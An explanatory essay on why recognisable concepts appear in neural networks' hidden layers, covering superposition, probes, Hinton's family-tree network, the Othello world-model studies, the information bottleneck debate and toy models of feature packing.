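# Superposition and compression: why concepts are found in the hidden layers of neural networks

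## What is found in hidden layers, and what needs explaining?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Its designers choose the layers and the task. An automatic procedure called training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern how each layer transforms the one before, until the outputs come close to the right answers on a large set of examples. In the hidden layers, those between input and output, researchers find numbers that track recognisable things, such as lamps, the French language or sadness, although nobody trained the network to report them. They also find that these things seldom match individual units one to one. A common explanation for both findings is compression. Superposition is a form of compression in which a layer stores more properties than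 it has units.

### Layers, neurons and outputs

A layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most important such function here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each position in the resulting list is a neuron (often called a "unit" in work on images), and its value for a given input is the neuron's activation. The whole list is the layer's activation vector. In a layer with d neurons, this vector is a point in a d-dimensional space called activation space. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output.

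People decide in advance what a network's outputs mean, but they don't assign meanings to the numbers in its hidden layers. An image classifier produces one score per class, so a network that sorts photographs into 205 kinds of scene produces 205 scores. A language model produces one score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed vocabulary, which measures how strongly the model predicts that token will come next in the text.

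Most current language models are transformers, and their hidden layers come in two kinds. At each position in the text a transformer carries a running vector, the residual stream, which has the same width at every depth. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the work of layer ℓ as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

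h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The attention step, Attn, moves information between positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step works on each position separately. It maps the vector to a much wider set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to the width of the stream. Each step adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, one more set of weights turns the stream into token scores.

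### Concepts that nobody labelled

An early and clear case is the scene classifier with 205 outputs, which learned to detect objects without being given labels for them. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained it on 2.4 million images labelled only by scene, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery". They then studied a late hidden layer with 256 units. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most, cropped each image to the region responsible, and asked crowd workers to name the theme that 60 of these crops shared. By their count, 115 units did not detect objects, which leaves 141 that did. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp unit tuned to a particular type of lamp. The names are approximate, because the workers also marked crops that did not fit the theme, and in each layer only about 60%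 of units had a theme that fitted more than three-quarters of their images.

Language models need more care because their outputs include words for almost everything. A model has a score for the token "sad", but that score reflects whether "sad" comes next, not whether the passage describes somebody's sadness. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of the emotions a passage describes in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They then computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the residual stream over its stories, subtracting the average across all emotions, and removing some variation unrelated to emotion. Most of their results use vectors from about two-thirds of the way through the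 model.

These vectors respond to situations as well as to emotion words. The sadness vector matched the model's activations on a message that said a dog had died that morning but named no feeling. When the researchers changed only the dose in a sentence about taking a painkiller, from safe to dangerous, the readings along the emotion vectors shifted too. The study is good evidence that the activations carry these concepts, but weak evidence that the model divides emotion into these same categories, because Sofroniew and colleagues chose the 171 emotion words themselves.

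### Features as directions

In the scene classifier, a concept often had one or more units of its own. Each emotion vector instead has an entry for every dimension of the residual stream, so it specifies a direction in activation space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and on the usual view each feature has such a direction.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer with two neurons that stores colours. Red has the direction (1, 0) and blue has the direction (0, 1), so purple, which is red and blue together, is (1, 1). A colour with 0.8 of red and 0.3 of blue has the activation vector (0.8, 0.3). We can read off the amount of red by multiplying this vector by the red direction, entry by entry, and adding the results: 0.8 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.8.

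Each neuron here stands for one colour. If we turn both directions by 45 degrees, red becomes (0.71, 0.71) and blue becomes (−0.71, 0.71), and the same colour is stored as about (0.35, 0.78). Both neurons now change when the amount of either red or blue changes, so neither has a simple meaning. Yet multiplying by the new red direction still gives 0.8, and multiplying by the new blue direction still gives 0.3. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rotation to make the point that the choice of axes affects whether neurons look mixed, but not the angles between feature directions.

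The linear representation hypothesis extends the picture from two colours to everything a layer represents. In the form that Shi and colleagues adopt, there are n properties with directions w₁ to wₙ such that, for inputs x of the kind the network normally receives,

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρₙ(x)wₙ

where h(x) is the activation vector and ρⱼ(x) is the strength of property j in the input. One property might be "is written in French". The word "linear" covers less than it may seem to. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out, the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Working out that a text is French may take several layers of nonlinear computation; the hypothesis only concerns how the layer stores the result.

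Researchers disagree about how much of a network the hypothesis describes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The weak version has a good deal of support. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples to the strong version, including features that occupy several interacting subspaces, and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two parts of the hypothesis, that features are stored as a sum and that they can be recovered by simple multiplication, as in the colour example. Storing features as a sum is enough to make them recoverable this way when the two colours are at right angles, but not when directions overlap.

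The standard way to look for a named feature is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activation vectors as input. To find out whether a layer represents French, a researcher runs French and non-French sentences through the network and trains the probe to tell the two sets of vectors apart, without changing the network. A linear probe does this with one weight per neuron and a threshold. If it also succeeds on new sentences, the layer contains the information in a form that is easy to extract.

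That is a modest result, because a network can carry information that it never uses. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see how its behaviour changes. Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion vectors to the residual stream while the model chose between pairs of activities. Adding the "blissful" vector where the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. A linear probe can also fail when the feature is present. Shi and colleagues give cases where a nonlinear method recovers a feature that no linear method can read accurately.

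### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

If features are directions, a neuron is a direction along one of the axes, and a feature could in principle have a neuron to itself. Some features do, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To test whether the neuron was detecting a visual detail shared by all three, the researchers generated images that would activate it as strongly as possible. The images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no common element.

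In the same network, one middle layer has a neuron that detects cars, with windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that appear to mainly detect dogs, and has no neuron purely for cars. Because the network had a clean car neuron before it mixed the signal with others, it is hard to argue that cars and dogs were too entangled to separate.

Polysemantic neurons are common. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* claims that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has found some. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with a single clear meaning exist in the models they studied but seem rare in large language models.

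Mixed neurons should not be surprising in the residual stream, because nothing there makes the axes special. An engineer could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights that read from it and write to it to match, and get essentially the same model with different "neurons". A feature therefore has no reason to lie along one axis rather than between two. In the wide layers inside the MLP steps, however, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives features some reason to line up with the axes. Mixed neurons need explaining mainly in layers with this kind of function, which include the layers of InceptionV1.

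### Two puzzles and two kinds of compression

Two things need explaining. The first is why concepts that appear in no label turn up inside the network and not at its output. Part of the answer is that people have already decided what every output score stands for, so if a scene classifier has a lamp detector, it has to be in a hidden layer. It is harder to explain why training on scene labels should produce a lamp detector at all. The second thing to explain is why concepts so rarely match single neurons, even in layers where the neurons' axes are special.

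The argument from compression offers an answer to both. On this argument, a network has limited room, so it stores the meanings that help with its task instead of the surface detail of its inputs, and it packs those meanings together. "Semantic compression" is a loose name for this argument rather than a settled term. The phrase also refers to a different problem, that of finding the shortest message that keeps a given meaning. *Statistical Mechanics of Semantic Compression* (Can, 2026) treats that problem mathematically, representing each message as a point in a space of meanings and looking for a shorter message whose point is close by. For example, the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, which uses every letter of the alphabet, can be shortened by deleting words or by replacing it with "a famous pangram". This problem is about shortening text, and it arises whether or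 not a neural network is involved.

Applied to hidden layers, "compression" covers two largely unrelated operations, discarding and packing. Discarding means keeping the information that helps with the task and losing the rest. *Layer by Layer* (2025) uses the word in this sense when it describes research on whether middle layers discard noise and retain essential features. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) does too when it describes a view of learning as a trade-off between compressing the input and preserving what is useful for prediction. Packing means storing the retained features along overlapping directions, so that a layer can hold more of them than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues use "compression" in this sense in their experiments on very small networks, as does the title of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025).

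Later layers cannot recover a property from a layer that has discarded it. Packing keeps every property but makes the readings less accurate. In the colour example, suppose the layer must also store green. In two dimensions, a third direction cannot be at right angles to both of the others, so the best arrangement spaces the three evenly, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). A pure green input then gives a reading of −0.5 along the red direction instead of the correct value of zero, an error called interference.

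A layer can discard properties or pack them without doing both. Imagine inputs with 1,000 distinguishable properties and a layer of 100 neurons. If the task depends on only 80 of the properties, the layer can discard the other 920 and give each remaining property a direction at right angles to the rest, without packing. If the task depends on 400, the layer must pack or lose something useful, even after discarding the other 600. Discarding could therefore help with the puzzle about location, since it concerns which properties remain inside a network. But it doesn't explain why the remaining properties should share neurons when there are enough for each to have its own.

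## Why would a network form concepts that appear in neither its inputs nor its outputs?

Discarding information can explain why a network forms unlabelled concepts only if the network tends to lose surface detail and keep meaningful properties. The argument that networks do this has five steps.

1. The data fix what a network's input units stand for, and the task fixes what its output units stand for.
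2. Neither fixes what the hidden units stand for, so training can use them for anything that helps turn inputs into correct outputs.
3. A network has too little room to store a separate answer for every case, and it has to get new cases right as well as old ones.
4. A property that many cases share, and that bears on the answer, helps with all of those cases at once. A detail peculiar to one case helps only with that one.
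5. Training therefore tends to fill hidden layers with useful, widely shared properties and to lose the rest.

The claims about inputs and outputs are nearly true by definition, so the argument depends mostly on the claims about room and shared properties. Even if the argument succeeds, it predicts only that the properties will be useful, not that people would recognise them.

Schmidhuber (2008) argues more generally in *Driven by Compression Progress* that a network that compresses its past observations by learning to predict them will form internal symbols for whatever keeps recurring. The sun comes up every day, so a short, reusable code for daylight takes less space than the raw data stored each time. Schmidhuber says predictive networks often form such codes, but the evidence has to come from looking inside particular networks.

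### How hidden units get their meanings

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), an early paper on the standard method for training neural networks, points out that the task does not specify the desired states of the hidden units. The learning procedure has to determine when each unit should be active, which amounts to determining what the unit represents.

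Their procedure starts from the total error, E = ½ Σ (y − d)², where y is the activity of an output unit, d is the desired activity, and the sum runs over all output units and training cases. It then changes each weight w by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error:

Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

For an output unit, the calculation begins with the gap y − d. A hidden unit has no desired activity, so the calculation works backwards from the layer above:

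∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ (∂E/∂xⱼ) wⱼᵢ

Here yᵢ is the activity of hidden unit i, xⱼ is the total input to unit j in the next layer, and wⱼᵢ is the weight between them. Training pushes unit i towards whatever activity would reduce the errors of the later units, and nothing else determines its meaning.

Some tasks are impossible without hidden units. Suppose a network has six on/off inputs and must report whether the pattern is symmetrical about its centre. No single input is evidence for or against symmetry, so adding up evidence from each input separately fails. A network with two hidden units learned the task in 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. The weights to each hidden unit from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs in a symmetrical pattern cancelled out and left both hidden units off. Any other pattern turned one of them on.

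### The family-tree network

The hidden units in that example hold little more than the answer in reverse. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes a network whose hidden units came to represent several properties that were not part of the answer.

The network learned facts about an English family and an Italian family, which had 12 people each and family trees of the same shape. Each fact links two people by one of 12 relationships, such as father, niece or aunt, and the two trees contain 104 facts. The network received a person and a relationship and had to produce the other person. For example, given "Colin" and "has aunt", it should turn on the output units for both of Colin's aunts.

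The input had 24 units for people and 12 for relationships, with one unit active in each group. Each group fed its own set of 6 hidden units. Those 12 hidden units fed a central layer of 12, which fed a layer of 6, which fed 24 output units, one per person. Hinton gave each person a separate input unit to remove every hint about which people were alike. Colin's input pattern is no more similar to his sister's than to an Italian grandmother's.

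The network trained on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 sweeps, after which it got all 100 right. Hinton then examined the weights from the 24 input units for people to the 6 hidden units they fed. One hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation. A third encoded a person's branch of the family. No input or output unit stood for any of these properties.

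Such concepts are useful because they allow simple rules. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989), a later survey, gives the examples that the father of an Italian is Italian and the father of a middle-aged person is old. A few such rules cover a large share of the facts. Most of the hidden units also ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same code as the Italian in the same position in the other family, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other.

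Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it on the four facts left out of training. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Eight answers is a small sample, but a network relying on direct associations would have done badly, because the person named in a held-out question had appeared only with other answers during training. The direct correlation between that person and the right answer was therefore negative. On the test questions, the output unit for the matching person in the other family also became slightly active, which seems to be a side effect of using similar codes for both people.

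None of the six units encoded a person's sex, which is surprising in a task about fathers and aunts. Hinton's explanation is that each of the 12 relationship terms already fixes the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person in the question adds no information. One of the six relationship units did encode the sex of the answer. If the list had included a term like "spouse", the sex of the first person would have mattered, and Hinton expects there would have been more pressure to encode it.

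The family trees show that the network can discard a person's sex without losing any accuracy. Colin and his sister Charlotte have the same parents, uncles and aunts. Colin has a sister and Charlotte has a brother, but no fact concerns a brother of Colin's or a sister of Charlotte's, so the network could give the two the same hidden code and still answer every question about them. All 24 people pair off in this way, one man with one woman, so 12 codes would be enough. Hinton's evidence that the network did discard sex is a little weaker, because he interpreted the units one at a time and could have missed a property spread thinly over several.

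### How much of this is due to limited room?

I think the narrow layer is only part of the reason the network forms concepts, though Hinton makes it sound like the cause when he writes that the information about each person has to be "squeezed through a narrow bottleneck" of six units. Six units are too few for each person to have their own, so people have to share units. But even if each unit could only be on or off, six of them would have 64 possible patterns, which is enough to give 24 people arbitrary codes.

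If the codes were arbitrary, the later layers would have to treat each person as a special case, and nothing learned about one person would apply to another. Hinton makes this point about random patterns, which can store facts but rule out sensible generalisation. So people share units because the layer is narrow, and the sharing follows nationality and generation because this lets the later layers use simple rules.

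Besides the width of its layers, a network can be limited by the size of its weights. Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change, so a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. This favours economical solutions in wide layers as well as narrow ones. But limits that are too tight can hinder training. Rumelhart and colleagues found that training got stuck in poor solutions only when a network had barely enough connections for its task, and that adding a few more let it get around them.

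### Broad distinctions before fine ones

There is also a reason to expect shared properties that doesn't depend on a narrow layer: they are faster to learn. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, show this for a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function. It takes an item x, such as a canary, and predicts a list of its properties:

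ŷ = W²W¹x

W¹ and W² are the two sets of weights. Without a nonlinear function, the hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it changes how the network learns in a way that Saxe and colleagues could solve exactly.

They use a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to break the correlations between items and properties into modes. Each mode pairs a distinction among the items with the properties that go with it, and has a strength s. A version of their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). Up to a common scale, the mode for what all four share has strength √7, or about 2.65, and the mode separating animals from plants has strength √3, or about 1.73. The modes separating bird from fish and tree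 from flower each have strength 1.

Starting from very small weights, the time to learn a mode to within ε of its final strength is approximately

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ sets the unit of time. With ε at 0.001, the network learns what all the items share by about 3.0τ, animals versus plants by 4.3τ, and the two fine distinctions by 6.9τ. If we remove the hidden layer, the formula becomes t = τ ln(s/ε), and every mode takes between 6.9τ and 7.9τ. The broad distinctions then have no head start.

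The network in this example has no input or output for "animal", but its hidden layer has a direction for it, with the canary and the salmon towards one end and the oak and the rose towards the other. The solution fixes the hidden layer only up to a rotation, so this direction need not line up with any neuron. During training, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly goes up for a while, because the network learns what animals have in common before it learns to separate birds from fish.

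Saxe and colleagues also work out how widely shared a property has to be. Suppose a category has K₀ items out of N₀, and K_f features out of N_f that tend to occur in those items. Each of these features has probability p within the category, and features have probability q elsewhere. The network learns the category only if

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K₀K_f / √(N₀N_f)

is greater than 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features gives C = 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 30 items and 30 features gives 0.71, and the network does not learn it at all.

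This is the most precise support for the claim that training favours shared properties, but it assumes very small starting weights and nearly uncorrelated inputs, and real networks are not linear. It is also better evidence that networks learn shared properties first than that they discard fine distinctions, because in the four-item example a network that trains for long enough learns those distinctions too and loses nothing.

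### The board state in a network trained on Othello moves

The best-studied later case comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of moves, such as "C5", and its output was a score for each possible next move, so the state of the board appeared in neither.

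The network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Legal moves in Othello depend on where the discs are and whose turn it is, not on the order in which the discs were placed. Many different games can therefore lead to the same board state, and if hidden layers discard differences that don't affect the output, they should represent that state. Li and colleagues trained nonlinear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probe had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%.

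However, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board from information about the moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this doubt by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. The network had stored the board in a simple form, but relative to the current player.

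Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this board by changing the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of wrong moves fell from 2.68 to 0.12 with the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a direction to the residual stream, averaging 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they removed a disc.

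Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, discuss the Othello network as a possible case of emergence through compression, but they call the evidence that the board model causes the predictions weak. That seems too harsh given how precisely the edits work. They have better support for questioning how compact the board model is, citing research that describes it as a large "bag of heuristics". The network can also predict moves without first working out the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board.

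Later work suggests that the representation is more like a shared code. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. Directions found with one game's probe could edit the network's representation of the board in the other game nearly as well as that game's own directions. When two games had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares, their directions matched almost perfectly after a rotation, with a similarity of 0.98 against 0.68 for random directions, much as Hinton's English and Italian families had matching codes. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) found that the 192 board directions (64 squares with three states each) can be built by combining codes for squares with codes for their contents.

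Other results show limits to how much the network relies on the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports on models that made legal Othello moves nearly 100% of the time. After further training on small new tasks, these models did not generalize from the new examples in a way that followed the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite a related finding about a network trained on championship games, which predicts a move after one opening but rejects it after another, although both lead to the same board. Li and colleagues had only about 140,000 championship games, so the network had much less data from which to learn the regularity, although those games also differ in kind from random ones.

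Cao and colleagues looked for the rules of the game in the network trained on random games. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and tell three kinds of violation apart. Cao and colleagues left for future work whether changing the activations along the directions the probes found would change the network's moves.

The Othello network also suggests that "limited room" should refer to the number of weights relative to the training data, rather than the width of a layer. Its residual stream has 512 dimensions, more than enough for 192 board directions, so a narrow layer can't be what forced it to represent the board. But its training games contain up to 1.2 billion moves, or about 47 for each of its 25.3 million weights, which is far too many for it to memorise.

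### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek gave discarding a general mathematical form in *The Information Bottleneck Method* (1999). Let X be the input, Y the correct answer and T the representation in between. The mutual information I(X;T) is the number of bits that T reveals about X. The best representation minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

so it pays for every bit it keeps about the input and earns β for every bit it keeps about the answer. In the family trees, if each person is equally likely, a separate code for everyone carries log₂ 24 = 4.58 bits. Giving each man the same code as the woman he pairs with reduces this to log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits. As long as the relationship is known, this loses nothing about the answer, so the objective favours dropping sex.

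The objective defines a good representation but does not show that ordinary training finds one. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) argued that training does. In their experiments, the hidden layers gained information about the answer during a short first phase, then lost information about the input during a much longer second phase. They linked this second phase, compression, to the network's success on new cases.

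Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) replied in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* that the second phase came largely from the activation function. The original networks used tanh, which squashes every activation into the range −1 to 1. As the weights grow during training, more activations end up near −1 or 1. If a researcher measures information by sorting activations into 30 bins, a unit can carry up to 4.9 bits early in training, but only about 1 bit once nearly all its activations fall into the two end bins. ReLU has no upper limit, and the ReLU networks in their experiments showed no compression phase. Some networks also did well on new cases without compressing.

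Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) analysed a deeper problem with the measurement in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. If a network adds no noise and different inputs produce different activations, then the activations identify the input exactly, however close together they are. The true value of I(X;T) is then constant or infinite throughout training. The binned estimate falls because the activations cluster together. This clustering is real, and it matters if later layers can't use tiny differences, but the estimated number of bits depends on the bin size or on how much noise the researcher adds.

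Papers from 2025 and 2026, including *Layer by Layer* and *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, still use this theory's vocabulary, but that does not show that the compression phase is a general law of training. The objection about measurement is mathematical, so it applies to new language models as much as to the small networks of 2017. Any claim that a model compresses its input therefore has to specify the bins or the noise used to measure the compression.

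The argument from discarding requires only that hidden layers lose information irrelevant to the task. They can still gain information overall, and they don't need a separate compression phase. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested whether hidden layers lose irrelevant information by using inputs with a relevant part and an irrelevant part. The layers lost information about the irrelevant part while the network was learning the task, not in a later phase.

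## How can a layer hold more features than it has dimensions?

A network that has discarded what its task doesn't need still has to store the rest, and it can do so in several ways. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares some of them using an example that Thorpe devised for neuroscience in 1989. In the example, neurons that are either on or off represent 16 objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours.

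### Three codes for the same objects

Suppose objects come in four colours and four shapes. A local code uses 16 neurons, one for each combination, such as red triangle or red square. A compositional code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a red triangle turns on two neurons. A dense code uses only four. Four on/off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns, and the code assigns one to each object arbitrarily. Olah treats this as the extreme case of superposition, since four neurons store 16 unrelated items.

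The choice of code affects what the next layer can do. With a local code, a weighted sum can pick out black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. With a compositional code, no weighted sum can do this, because the sums for the two wanted objects add up to the same total as the sums for the two unwanted ones. But with a compositional code, whatever the next layer learns about green applies to every green object. With the dense code, usually no weighted sum picks out the green objects, and the layer can store only one object at a time.

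Hinton's family-tree network mainly used a compositional code, with different units for nationality, generation and branch of the family. Such a code doesn't let a layer represent more properties than it has units.

Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same activation patterns. A layer of d on/off neurons has 2^d patterns. If n properties can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so n can't exceed d. If the layer only has to represent one item at a time, it can represent 2^d different items.

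Most real properties fall between these extremes. They combine, but only a few are active at once, a condition called sparsity. Patterns that would have stood for very unlikely combinations can then represent other properties. For example, in another of Thorpe's codes, neurons A and B together stand for green, and D and E together stand for square. Colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes, but a colour can still combine with a shape. When activations can take any value, each set of neurons becomes a direction, and sets that share neurons become directions that overlap.

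### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of each other. The layer has one dimension. It stores the first feature along the direction +1 and the second along −1, so its activation is

h = x₁ − x₂

To read the features back, we use ReLU(h) for the first and ReLU(−h) for the second. With p = 0.05, there are four cases:

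| Active features | Probability | h | Readings | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

The readings are wrong only when both features are active, so the average error is 2p² = 0.005. We could instead store the first feature perfectly and always report the second as absent. This is wrong whenever the second feature is active, so the average error is p = 0.05, ten times as large. Packing is better whenever p is below one half. If we guess the second feature's average value instead of zero, the alternative's error falls slightly, to p(1 − p) = 0.0475, and packing is better only when p is below one third.

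The ReLU is essential because a linear estimate can't respond to positive values of h while ignoring negative ones. The best linear estimate of the first feature is p + h/2, which gives 0.55 when only the first feature is active, 0.05 when neither is, and −0.45 when only the second is. As a result, the linear estimate explains exactly half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. The ReLU readings explain 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is about 95% here and approaches 100% as p falls.

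The linear estimates have a total error of p(1 − p) over the two features. Dropping one feature and guessing its average gives the same error, so packing in both features has no benefit with a linear readout.

### Three features in a plane

Placing red, green and blue 120 degrees apart works for a similar reason. When only one colour is active, the other two readings are −0.5 times its strength. A ReLU replaces them with zero, so the result is exact at any strength.

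If all three colours are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, just as when none is active. No method of reading the layer can distinguish the two cases. More generally, adding the same amount of all three colours never changes the vector. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of a dark red, with amounts (⅓, 0, 0), which has the same vector as a salmon pink, (1, ⅔, ⅔).

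When two colours are active, the simple readout can fail. Suppose red has strength 1 and green 0.3. The readings are 0.85 for red, −0.2 for green and −0.65 for blue, so the ReLU sets green to zero. But as long as no more than two colours are ever active, the vector determines both strengths exactly, and a more elaborate decoder could recover them.

Higher-dimensional spaces allow smaller overlaps. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, in which every pair of directions has a dot product of either 1/7 or −1/7. If each feature is either on or off and three are on, a feature that is off has a reading of at most 3/7, and one that is on has a reading of at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7. A threshold between those values always identifies the right three. With four on, both limits are 4/7, so some combinations can fail, but many larger combinations still work. In the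 case they illustrate, six features are on, and only those six have readings above 6/7.

### A small network that learns to pack

In all these examples, a person chose the directions. Elhage and colleagues built a toy network to test whether training by itself would produce similar arrangements.

Each input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The list represents the activations of an imagined larger network with a separate neuron for every feature. A low p reflects how rare most features are in real data. For example, most parts of a photograph don't contain a dog's head, and most words don't refer to Martin Luther King.

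The network first squeezes the list into d dimensions:

h = Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Here wᵢ, a column of the matrix W, is the direction for feature i. The network then reads every feature back along the same direction, adds a number called a bias, and applies a ReLU:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

For a single feature, this amounts to

x̂ᵢ = ReLU( |wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the feature's own signal, the sum is the interference from other features, and bᵢ is the bias. A positive bias lets the network output the average value of a feature it drops, and a negative bias can cut off small amounts of interference for a feature it packs in with others.

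Training adjusts W and b to minimise the error

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where the outer sum is over inputs and Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The toy network has no task except to copy its input, so the importance weights stand in for how much each feature would help with a real task. Detecting floppy ears, for example, matters a great deal to a network that has to tell breeds of dog apart.

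Elhage and colleagues began with five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was active with probability p = 0.2, it stored the four most important features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At p = 0.1, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

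Unlike opposite pairs, the pentagon produces false readings that a ReLU alone doesn't remove. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, so each active feature produces small positive readings for its two neighbours. The trained network used a slightly negative bias to reduce these readings, and lengthened the directions to make up for the lost signal. Removing the false readings entirely would take a squared length of about 1.45 and a bias of about −0.45. A feature at full strength would then correctly read 1, but a feature at half strength would read only 0.28 instead of 0.5.

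Larger versions behaved in much the same way. With 20 features and five dimensions, a comparison network without the ReLU kept only the five most important features, whatever the value of p. The ReLU network did the same when features were always active. As features became rarer, it began to pack the less important ones, mostly in opposite pairs, and eventually packed them all. Elhage and colleagues report that researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each independently reproduced some of these basic results.

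### Why a ReLU makes overlap cheap

The error formula explains much of this behaviour. Elhage and colleagues split the expected error according to how many features are active. As p falls, inputs with several active features become much rarer than inputs with one, so the error on inputs with one active feature matters most. When that feature has strength 1, its contribution summed over all features is

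Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

The first sum is small if the network represents each feature well, and the second is the error from interference. In a linear network, the corresponding interference term is (wᵢ·wⱼ)², so positive and negative products of the same size add the same error. With a ReLU, a negative product adds no error as long as only one feature is active at a time. This is why opposite pairs and triangles work so well. A negative bias also removes the error from slightly positive products.

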